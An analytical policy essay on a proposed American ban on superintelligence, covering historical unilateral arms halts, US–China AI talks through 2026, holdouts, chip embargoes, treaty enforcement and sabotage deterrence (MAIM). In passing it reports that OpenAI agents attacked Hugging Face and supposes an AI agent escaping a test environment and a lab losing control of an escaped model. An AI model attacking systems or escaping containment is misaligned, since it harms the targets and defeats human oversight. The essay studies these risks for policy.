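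In June 1963 Kennedy made a narrower promise, that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states refrained too. Eight weeks later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests, which were much harder to detect from a distance. In "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated that year's events as a partial test of ideas like Osgood's and found that Moscow had answered several American gestures. But Kennedy gave up little, because both countries kept testing underground. Negotiators had also been working on a treaty for five years by then.

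Gorbachev tried a fixed term in August 1985, when he stopped Soviet nuclear tests until the end of the year and asked the United States to join. The Reagan administration refused and went on testing. Gorbachev extended the halt several times before resuming tests in February 1987. The halt still achieved something, because the Soviet Union let American scientists set up monitoring equipment near its main test site, which helped show that outsiders could verify a ban. It is also a warning that a fixed term can be hard to keep short, since a halt planned for five months lasted more than 18.

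Congress has written a conditional ban before. A 1992 law banned American nuclear tests after September 1996, but the ban would lapse if a foreign state tested after that date. India and Pakistan met that condition in 1998, but President Clinton did not resume testing. A legislator could write a superintelligence ban in the same form, but its trigger would be harder to detect, because seismometers around the world record nuclear explosions, while a secret training run leaves no comparable trace.

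President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in November 1969 is the clearest case of a country stopping alone and asking nothing in return. He said these weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", which is close to what supporters of a ban say about superintelligence. The Soviet Union had insisted on dealing with chemical and biological weapons in one treaty, but in March 1971 it accepted a separate ban on biological ones. The two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

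The Soviet Union then broke the Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale. The convention had no inspections, and within about two years of signing, Moscow had set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organization that hid much of its weapons work. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe this history in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, wrote in his memoir that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and assumed the Americans were hiding their own program. The American halt was real, which suggests that even a country that sincerely stops first may not persuade a rival that can't check.

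Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons did the United States little military harm. His advisers thought them slow and unreliable, and American nuclear forces deterred attack without them. The Soviet Union cheated for almost two decades without gaining the power to dictate terms to anyone. If superintelligence is decisive, a rival that cheated for one year might gain that power.

On September 27, 1991, weeks after a failed coup in Moscow raised fears about who controlled Soviet warheads, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical ones off its ships. He did not wait for a treaty. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. Susan Koch, a former Pentagon official, describes the episode in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–1992* (2012). Neither side could inspect the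 other's withdrawals, and American officials later complained that Russia hadn't completed them.

Bush gave up weapons that had lost most of their purpose when the Cold War ended in Europe. Gorbachev also wanted better relations with Washington and could not afford the arms race. Chinese leaders today are under no such pressure, and Americans who oppose a ban believe superintelligence will be the most valuable weapon ever built.

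In all these cases the country that went first could safely wait for a response, because it kept a nuclear arsenal that made the other side's cheating survivable and the balance of power changed over years. An AI lead of seven months could disappear before a legislature had decided whether the other side had responded. The parallels are therefore most useful for small or brief steps, and for a world in which superintelligence is still many years away.

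### What each design gives up without a response

The table assumes that the United States starts seven months ahead, that China keeps its present pace and ignores the offer, and that American companies resume at their old speed when a halt ends.

| Design | Position after six months | Position after a year | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once, no end date | United States ahead by 1 month | China ahead by 5 months | 7 months, if the halt lasts, after which China leads |
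| Three-month halt that lapses | United States ahead by 4 months | United States ahead by 4 months | 3 months |
| Promise to stop when China does | United States ahead by 7 months | United States ahead by 7 months | None |
| Negotiate first | United States ahead by 7 months | United States ahead by 7 months | None |

These numbers could somewhat understate the lead. ChinaTalk's writer thinks it is about two months longer than comparisons of released models suggest, because American companies often hold back their best models for months. The numbers could also understate how much a temporary halt would shrink the lead. If companies needed a month to restart, a three-month halt would set them back four months. Three such halts in a row, the kind of extension Gorbachev kept granting, would put China two months ahead even if companies could restart immediately.

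The conditional promise and the treaty give up none of the lead, but while the United States waits, companies keep building the systems it hopes to prohibit. If superintelligence is two years away and the talks take three, the United States will have kept its lead but failed to prevent superintelligence. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely should count the time spent waiting as a loss, just as someone who fears China counts the time spent in a one-sided halt as a loss.

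The Soviet replies give a rough idea of how long an offer should stay open. Moscow took eight days to answer Bush, eight weeks to sign a treaty after Kennedy's promise, and 16 months to accept a separate ban on biological weapons. A three-month halt would have been long enough for the first two replies, but the third took longer than any halt that a seven-month lead could cover. Congress could combine the designs with a three-month halt that would be extended only if China had verifiably stopped by then. If any extension required a new vote, the United States would lose at most three months plus the time needed to restart.

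## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

In three years of meetings on AI, Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss its risks, to warn each other about serious incidents, and to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. None of these commitments is legally binding, and none limits how powerful a system either country may build. Neither government has offered the other any kind of halt. The record therefore shows that a mutual halt is not available today, but it is much weaker evidence about whether China would accept one.

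After most meetings, each government publishes its own account, called a readout, and the two often differ. If both readouts include a promise, that is good evidence of an agreement. A promise in only one may be real, or it may be what that government hoped to hear or wanted its public to believe.

### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

In November 2023 the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. They warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together and to meet again, but set no limit on what anyone could build. The next day a smaller group, which did not include China, agreed that governments should help test new models before release.

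Two weeks later President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The US government said its delegation had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese government said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round of the AI talks before Biden left office.

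Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to both governments' readouts. This was easy to promise, since neither government had shown any wish to give AI that control. The promise only restricts how a country uses AI, so a government could develop a superintelligence without breaking it, as long as the system obeyed.

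### Beijing and Washington in 2026

After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese spokesman said that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, published two days earlier, covers aircraft, beef, poultry, rare earths, Iran and North Korea, but not AI.

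In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described plans for the first such talks under Trump. The one-sided account was right in this case, and officials held the talks in September alongside trade negotiations, a few days before Xi came to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, a description that gives almost no information about what anyone said.

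The Chinese and American accounts of the Washington summit, held from September 23 to 25, match closely. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh. It records an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has nearly the same sentences, but it uses "Super Intelligence" instead of AI and says the next exchange will happen "by November". Officials evidently settled the wording together, so we can be confident that the two governments promised only to talk.

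Both governments also said that their relationship should rest on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reported that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, then defined fairness as not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage". Wang was describing the relationship as a whole, and Washington did not agree to his definition. Applied to AI, it would forbid the United States to race for a decisive advantage and forbid China to exploit an American halt.

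### Shenzhen and the remarks that followed

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on November 10 that he expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, nobody had said who would staff the incident channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported that Trump and Xi would work out the details when they met in Shenzhen on November 19.

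That meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Iran and Taiwan. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries "should" coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Elsewhere the readout says the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, so the AI sentence is only Xi's proposal. The readout does not mention the incident channel, military AI or any joint rules.

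The American claims were much larger. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying, in a single sentence, both that humans must take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI must not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone that picks its own target, while the second might allow thousands of such drones if no single strike counted as major. Frudd (2026) notes in *Bessent* that the Pentagon had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks earlier, which makes the first version hard to believe.

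In either version, Bessent's rule goes further than the Lima promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Lima promise appears in both governments' written accounts, while the evidence for Bessent's rule is an American official's description in a television interview. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November 28 neither government had explained how the rule would work.

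Trump made his own announcement on November 20. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of the technology, adding that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details about what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The announcement was still a change for Trump, who had long said that regulating AI would help China.

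It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. According to The Korea Times, the September wording probably referred to the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, in which case the exchange did take place. The two governments may instead have meant a separate session between officials, but the Chinese readout mentions none, and neither Trump nor Bessent described one in his remarks afterwards.

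| Outcome | Whose account includes it | What it asks for | What it would need to limit development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Both signed it | Joint study of risks | A level of ability or computing power that no signatory may exceed |
| Lima understanding, 2024 | Both | Human control over nuclear use | A different subject, since it covers only use |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | Both | Exchanges of views | Shared tests, and results that would stop a training run |
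| Incident channel, 2026 | Both | A way to send warnings | A duty to stop the system involved, and a way to check |
| Human role in military decisions, 2026 | United States only | A person involved, at least in major operations | A different subject, since it covers only use |
| Joint guardrails, 2026 | United States only | Nothing specific yet | Any content at all |

### How the statements get misread as a ban

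The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so readers who take the term literally may mistake the new dialogue and the joint guardrails for a first step toward a ban.

When Trump promised in Shenzhen to oppose anything that would "stifle SI", he was defending the whole AI industry, including the chatbots and data centers that exist now. Reading his promise as a plan to build a superintelligence would be the same mistake in reverse.

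The two governments give different accounts of whether they agreed on the term "super intelligence". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use it, and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. Beijing replied that it respected the American wording but neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim about Xi, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. China's own text uses "AI" throughout.

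Supporters of a ban can read too much into "human control" as well, because Xi's phrase is vague enough to mean only that a person approves each training run.

Opponents of a ban can also overstate the importance of these statements. A legislator might cite the joint guardrails as a reason to drop the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, arguing that the president is already dealing with the danger. The statements would support either use only if both governments' accounts named a kind of system that neither country may build, and they do not.

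### Which government is the greater obstacle

For now, Washington is the obstacle, at least to opening negotiations. On September 26, the day after Xi's visit ended, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he added. He also said he was "not looking to open it up". He may have meant only that he wouldn't share American technology. But a verified halt would require each country to let outsiders check its largest data centers, and he would find that hard to offer while refusing to open American AI to China.

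A few hours before he met Xi in November, he told the other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). The objection to "globalist regulation" concerns international bodies and leaves room for a deal between two countries, but the objection to "anything to control and stifle SI" leaves very little room for a halt of any kind.

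Trump sounded more flexible after the meeting. Frudd reports that he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Investors have valued the leading AI and chip companies on the expectation of much more powerful systems, so even a halt that China fully observed would probably fail Trump's condition.

After Shenzhen, Bessent objected that there was no turning back and that American laboratories' lead protected the country from foreign AI, according to Infobae's *Donald Trump y Xi Jinping acordaron mantener el control humano* (2026). He also claimed that any AI attack we see comes from Chinese models. That is false as stated, because OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face in July, though he may have been thinking of criminals, who can download Chinese models freely. His argument works only against the United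 States stopping alone, because if both countries froze their AI at today's level, American defenders would still have the better systems.

Beijing has sounded more willing than Washington to cooperate on AI. In February 2025, China signed the Paris AI summit declaration, which the United States refused to sign. At the White House in September, Xi said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI "rather than guard against each other", according to a paraphrase in Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. But Xi has not proposed a halt, and in the Leuven model by Roussel and colleagues, the country that is behind is harder to bring into a pause.

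Chips would come up early in any negotiation. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The Treasury therefore runs the safety talks with China and drafts the restrictions that Beijing most resents. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the rule.

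American officials who say that China won't pause are making a prediction, because Beijing has not yet had occasion to refuse. Their own government has already refused. The officials could still be right, since Beijing might respond to an offer from Washington by insisting on chips first or rejecting inspectors. China would then be the greater obstacle.

### Whether talks lead to limits or replace them

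The hopeful view is that officials who have to warn each other about incidents must first agree on what counts as one, such as whether to include an AI agent that escapes a test environment but does no damage. Those definitions could later go into a treaty. Comparing testing methods would also help, since a limit on AI ability is useless if the two countries measure ability differently. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told CBS News that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to keep the relationship stable for longer.

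Cold War communication channels sometimes came shortly before arms limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere less than seven weeks later. In September 1987 they agreed to set up centers for exchanging warnings about nuclear risks, and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles signed that December used those centers for its notifications. But negotiators had been working on both treaties for years by then. The channels were useful to governments that already wanted limits, and there is little sign that they made governments want them.

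The record between Washington and Beijing is less encouraging. In 2015 Xi and President Obama promised that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking, and they set up a high-level dialogue and a hotline. Nobody could inspect compliance, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, Chinese officials would not take American diplomats' calls for hours. In August 2022 Beijing canceled several military dialogues to protest a visit to Taiwan by the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi. China has cut off channels when it is angry, which is when an incident would be most dangerous.

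The incident channel has another weakness. If a country's most advanced model escaped, a prompt warning would reveal to its rival how advanced the model was and that its developers had lost control of it. A government that believed it was in a race would be tempted to contain the problem before warning anyone.

Talks can also replace limits, because they give leaders something to announce. Bessent said that the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", as reassurance that the race would continue. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) similarly predicted that US-China diplomacy after the May summit would manage tensions but leave the core conflicts unresolved. Better communication may even weaken the pressure to stop if it makes racing feel safer.

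I expect the channels to matter mainly if one of the two leaders comes to want a limit for some other reason, such as a serious accident at home. Until then, they should be judged by whether they produce anything useful for setting a limit. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) asked in May whether the talks could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation, and six months later the talks had not visibly done so. A shared list of reportable incidents would be a modest start. An agreed set of tests for dangerous abilities would be worth more, and a level at which both countries had to stop training would be an actual limit.

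Three years after Bletchley, the two governments have a channel but no published procedures for it. Diplomacy at this pace might still produce a halt in time if superintelligence is ten years away, but almost certainly won't if it is two years away. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A halt will be more likely if both governments' written accounts of that meeting include the joint guardrails, and if those guardrails would require a company to stop doing something.

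## What happens if a state refuses or cheats

Even if the United States and China agreed to stop, opponents of a ban could argue that some other state would refuse to join, or that a member would cheat, and that this state would get superintelligence while everyone else complied. This argument is weaker than the one about China, because every other candidate is further behind and depends on chips that members of the agreement would control. But a halt that lasted for decades would give even a slow country plenty of time to catch up.

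### Who else could build it

Scher and colleagues estimate that the next closest actor after the United States and China is perhaps a couple of years behind, based on Artificial Analysis's comparison of countries' best models. This estimate, like their six months for China, is the time needed to match today's frontier. If superintelligence were two years of work beyond that frontier, a country 24 months behind would reach it in four years at the American pace, or in six if it slowed to half that pace after catching up.

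The country next closest to building superintelligence could easily be a democracy. France has Mistral and South Korea has LG, and both rely on the United States for security. Anyone who warns of an authoritarian holdout should name the state.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit in the MIRI draft, would take about four months on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. This assumes that each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is optimistic.

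**Russia** has few chips that outsiders can confirm. Yandex's Chervonenkis entered the public Top500 list in 2021 as Russia's fastest supercomputer. It has about 1,600 older Nvidia chips, each roughly a third as fast as an H100, and would need a little over six years for the run. But the list is voluntary, and some chips reach Russia despite sanctions. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia in five months. That model holds eight chips, so the shipments could have contained nearly 9,000, almost enough for the four-month run if Russia put them all in one place. Russia would also need people to do the work, and many of its AI researchers left after it invaded Ukraine.

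Russia may be more interested in stopping others than in building superintelligence itself. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) suggests that a country with a weak AI program might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. A verified halt in America and China would give Russia much of what it wanted without a war, though Russia might still refuse inspectors.

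**The Gulf states** have far better access to chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. Either allotment could complete the run in under three weeks. But both countries needed American permission to buy those chips and would need it again to replace them. They also recruit much of their AI talent from abroad.

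**North Korea** has money but no known large AI cluster. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency in February 2025. That would buy 48,000 H100s at the price Scher and colleagues give, but North Korea would also need a willing seller and enough electricity to run them. Stealing a finished model looks more feasible than training one.

**A company that relocates** could bring a state the expertise it lacks. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably critical. A Gulf state that offered them chips and citizenship could gain years of experience in a month. Their draft therefore makes each member responsible for its part of a project split between countries, such as one where a company in one country employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. They also point to a center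 founded in 1994 that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. Paying a few thousand AI researchers generously not to emigrate would cost very little compared with a data center.

Any of these holdouts could also start from models that Chinese companies have already released. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the American frontier when CAISI tested it, and nobody can recall the copies. A holdout might therefore be using a near-frontier model sooner than the estimated couple of years, though it would still need chips and people to advance much beyond that model.

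### Cutting off chips and trade

Advanced chips come from unusually few suppliers. Nvidia designs most AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Two or three companies supply most of the special memory the chips need. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, argues in the online magazine Persuasion that because there are so few suppliers, a ban can be enforced through export controls and sanctions on countries that stay out.

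Under the MIRI draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to any state outside the agreement. They could also stop outsiders from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. Members could buy chips freely for monitored use, which would give states a reason to join. Members would find it harder to get approval to sell chipmaking equipment, even to each other. Chips last only a few years, but a state that joined, built a factory and then left could go on making chips for much longer.

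China's membership would make the embargo much harder to evade. Under an American embargo without China, a holdout that couldn't buy chips from Nvidia could try Huawei, as countries can today, though Huawei is short of chips itself. Under the agreement, Chinese factories would have to refuse holdouts too, and China would have its own reasons to stop smuggling.

The embargo would weaken with time. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three a year, a project that takes 10,000 chips now will take about 1,100 in two years and about 40 in five. No customs service could reliably stop 40 chips. The draft restricts research for this reason, but a holdout's scientists could continue their work, and anything they published would help the next holdout. Chip controls might contain a holdout for several years, but they can't be relied on for the decades that MIRI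 has in mind unless the research restrictions also work almost everywhere.

Members could also impose trade sanctions, freeze assets and refuse visas. North Korea is a discouraging precedent. It left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006, and has kept its weapons despite years of sanctions. But North Korea can't make advanced AI chips itself, as it could plutonium. Sanctions would have more effect on the Gulf states, which depend on trade and on foreign suppliers for their data centers.

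### Protective action

If those measures failed, the MIRI draft would allow what it calls Protective Actions. A member with credible evidence that anyone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips, or destroy them by military force. The member would first have to try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in an emergency. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change the regime. The executive council would review the action afterwards.

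A member that left would remain a possible target. Before leaving, it would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make work, and mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China each shut down the other's chips.

The draft's main safeguard against escalation is its members' promise not to retaliate against a legitimate Protective Action, but a state outside the agreement has made no such promise. The draft also bases preemptive attacks on the right of self-defense in the UN Charter. The Charter recognizes that right "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would deny that training a model is an armed attack.

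In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that saving humanity could justify limited military action, or even war if the offending state escalated. They think a clear warning from the major powers would deter even a leader who didn't believe in the danger of superintelligence. That is plausible if the leader merely doubts the danger, but one who believes superintelligence is his only protection from those powers might respond to the warning by building it faster.

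### Threatening to disable a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty to begin. It is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each great power watches the others' AI projects. If one of them makes a bid for dominance, a rival secretly sabotages its project, perhaps by corrupting a training run. If that fails, the rival moves on to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centers, and finally to threats against other targets. The threat of this response is meant to deter states from making the bid.

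If MAIM worked, it would weaken the ceding argument even if the ban were unilateral. A country doesn't need a superintelligence to sabotage one, so the United States could stop its own project and still threaten China's. The threat might even be easier to defend, because nobody could say that the United States was trying to protect its own project from competition. But the United States would be threatening to attack a nuclear power, and critics doubt that the threat would work.

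#### Unclear red lines

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for deterrence, three of which concern the red line. The line must be clear and possible to monitor, and a country must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing it. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that companies are automating research gradually, so no single step would obviously justify an attack. By the time research was fully automated, superintelligence might be very close.

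Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague red lines also deter. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison only partly supports their point, because everyone would notice if the grid failed, but a foreign government might not notice a laboratory handing over the last fifth of its research to AI.

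#### Missed projects and false alarms

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two mistakes a government could make when monitoring a rival's AI progress. It could miss a breakthrough, just as DeepSeek's achievement with R1 surprised many American officials. Or it could see China stockpiling chips for a cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. If each side expects the other to make that second mistake, each has a reason to strike first. Spying doesn't fully solve this, because a government can't easily tell whether a foreign spy wants to measure its progress or steal its technology.

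Wildeford adds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a victim may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this doesn't matter, because sabotage stops a project whoever did it. But it does matter for escalation, because if Russia secretly wrecked an American training run, the United States might blame China.

#### Hidden or dispersed projects

Sabotage may only delay a determined developer. MIRI notes that the Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. An AI developer whose training run goes wrong can restart from a saved copy. It could also move its chips underground or spread the work across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja think today's data centers are too large and hot to bury easily, and that protecting them would take so much time and money that the developer would fall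 behind. Their view looks right for the next few years but less so later, when the same work will need fewer chips.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates how likely deterrence by sabotage is to succeed, with China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that Beijing would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then carry out effective sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that Washington would then back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance of success, which he defines as delaying AI by at least six months. Six months is shorter than China's present lag. His figures are guesses, but if they are anywhere near right, a legislator can't treat sabotage as a substitute for an agreement.

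#### Moving the line or calming the rival

MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Spies can count buildings more easily than they can judge a model's abilities, and states would have years to respond. The earlier line would also mean giving up some useful AI. With that change, MAIM begins to resemble the enforcement part of the MIRI treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja also see deterrence as a path toward verified agreements.

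Other writers want to reduce the fear that would make a state attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks at how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use a decisive advantage against them. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasize resilience. That is hard to reconcile with MAIM, because Hendrycks and his co-authors want AI projects to stay vulnerable, so that a rival that can still stop a project with a cyberattack has less reason to use missiles.

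### Cheating in secret

A member that wanted to cheat would need chips hidden from the count, electricity, and several hundred people who kept quiet. The 10,000 H100s used as the yardstick would need about 14 megawatts with cooling, roughly as much as 12,000 American homes. The largest AI data centers, as Miotti rightly says, use as much power as small cities and are easy to see from space. The Federation of American Scientists mapped one in the Emirates from free satellite images. But a 14-megawatt site could pass for a factory, so inspectors would depend more on chip sales records and on whistleblowers, to whom the MIRI draft offers asylum.

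Scher and colleagues think that a determined intelligence service would probably notice a large secret project but could miss a few researchers with ordinary hardware. At a known data center, inspectors on site should be able to tell whether the chips are training a new model, but remote monitoring isn't secure enough yet. Checking what people are doing with an existing model is harder. If models become able to do much of AI research themselves, a state could cheat by running a model that was already legal.

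The draft gives inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, too little time to move thousands of chips unseen. But the executive council must approve each such inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. Negotiators would do well to remove that veto, though even with it, each government could still use its own spies, and blocking an inspection would make a government look guilty.

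The effect of an undetected project depends on how fast it can advance. Suppose a secret project moves at a quarter of the American pace because it has few chips and can't recruit openly. In two years it would make six months' worth of progress. If China was seven months behind when the halt began, a Chinese project would then be about a month short of the American systems that existed at the start, while an American project would be six months past them. On these assumptions, China has more to fear from early cheating than the United States does.

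Suppose the other side has a 30 percent chance each year of discovering a secret project. The table shows the chance that the project would stay undiscovered until it reached superintelligence, depending on how long that took.

| Work remaining at the American pace | American project | Chinese project |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 years, 49% | 4.3 years, 21% |
| 2 years | 8 years, 6% | 10.3 years, 2.5% |

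Imperfect inspection could be good enough if the halt started early, but it would be poor protection if both countries waited until superintelligence was six months away. A Chinese cheater could skip some of the first seven months by stealing or distilling the leader's models.

### A holdout compared with an open race

Without a treaty, the best-equipped companies in two countries would race to build superintelligence, working openly and with all their chips. People who make the fallback argument often compare a treaty that fails to stop all cheating with a perfect treaty, rather than with this race.

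The numbers in this rough comparison are again invented. Suppose that in an open race there is a 90 percent chance that someone builds superintelligence, and a 15 percent chance that it then causes a catastrophe. The overall risk of catastrophe is 13.5 percent. Now suppose that under a treaty a holdout or cheater has a 10 percent chance of building it, and that haste and inexperience make catastrophe 50 percent likely if it succeeds. The overall risk is 5 percent. With these odds of catastrophe, the treaty is safer as long as the holdout's chance of success is below 27 percent.

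An opponent could reply that being ruled by a successful holdout would be as bad as any catastrophe. The full 10 percent would then count against the treaty, but that is still less than the race's 13.5 percent, which doesn't yet include the chance of being ruled by whoever wins. On numbers like these, the risk of a holdout doesn't justify preferring the race, though it is a reason to enforce the treaty well.

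The comparison leaves out war. If enforcing the treaty added a 5 percent chance of a war as bad as the other catastrophes, the treaty's total would be 10 percent on the first count and 15 on the second, which is worse than the race. But the race would also bring a risk of war. Rendall and colleagues think it would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in fighting, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the risk of escalation to rise under either deterrence or a race. Whether the treaty is less risky than the race therefore depends a good deal on how its members enforce it.

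### When enforcement could start the war

Refusing to sell chips is unlikely to start a war, but bombing a data center could. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that most sabotage between states has happened during wartime.

Using force is most dangerous when the target has nuclear weapons, as Russia and North Korea do. It would be safer against the Gulf states, which have none, but they are also the candidates that an embargo could stop most easily, so members would have less need for force. Supporters of a ban cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. Its immediate response was a missile attack on an American base in Qatar.

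Delaney notes that the target might also mistake a strike on one training project for the start of a wider war, because AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces. He lists further steps a saboteur could take, ending with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across a continent. Building large data centers far from cities and military bases, as the proponents of MAIM suggest, would reduce the risk of misreading an attack, but a country that planned to defy the treaty would have strong reasons not to do so.

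The evidence could also be wrong. The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 over weapons programs that turned out not to exist, before UN inspectors, who had found no sign of a revived nuclear program, had finished their work. The MIRI draft would let a single member attack on what it considered credible evidence and answer to the council afterward. A better rule would require inspectors to report before any attack if the suspected state lets them in, unless the project could be completed before the inspection.
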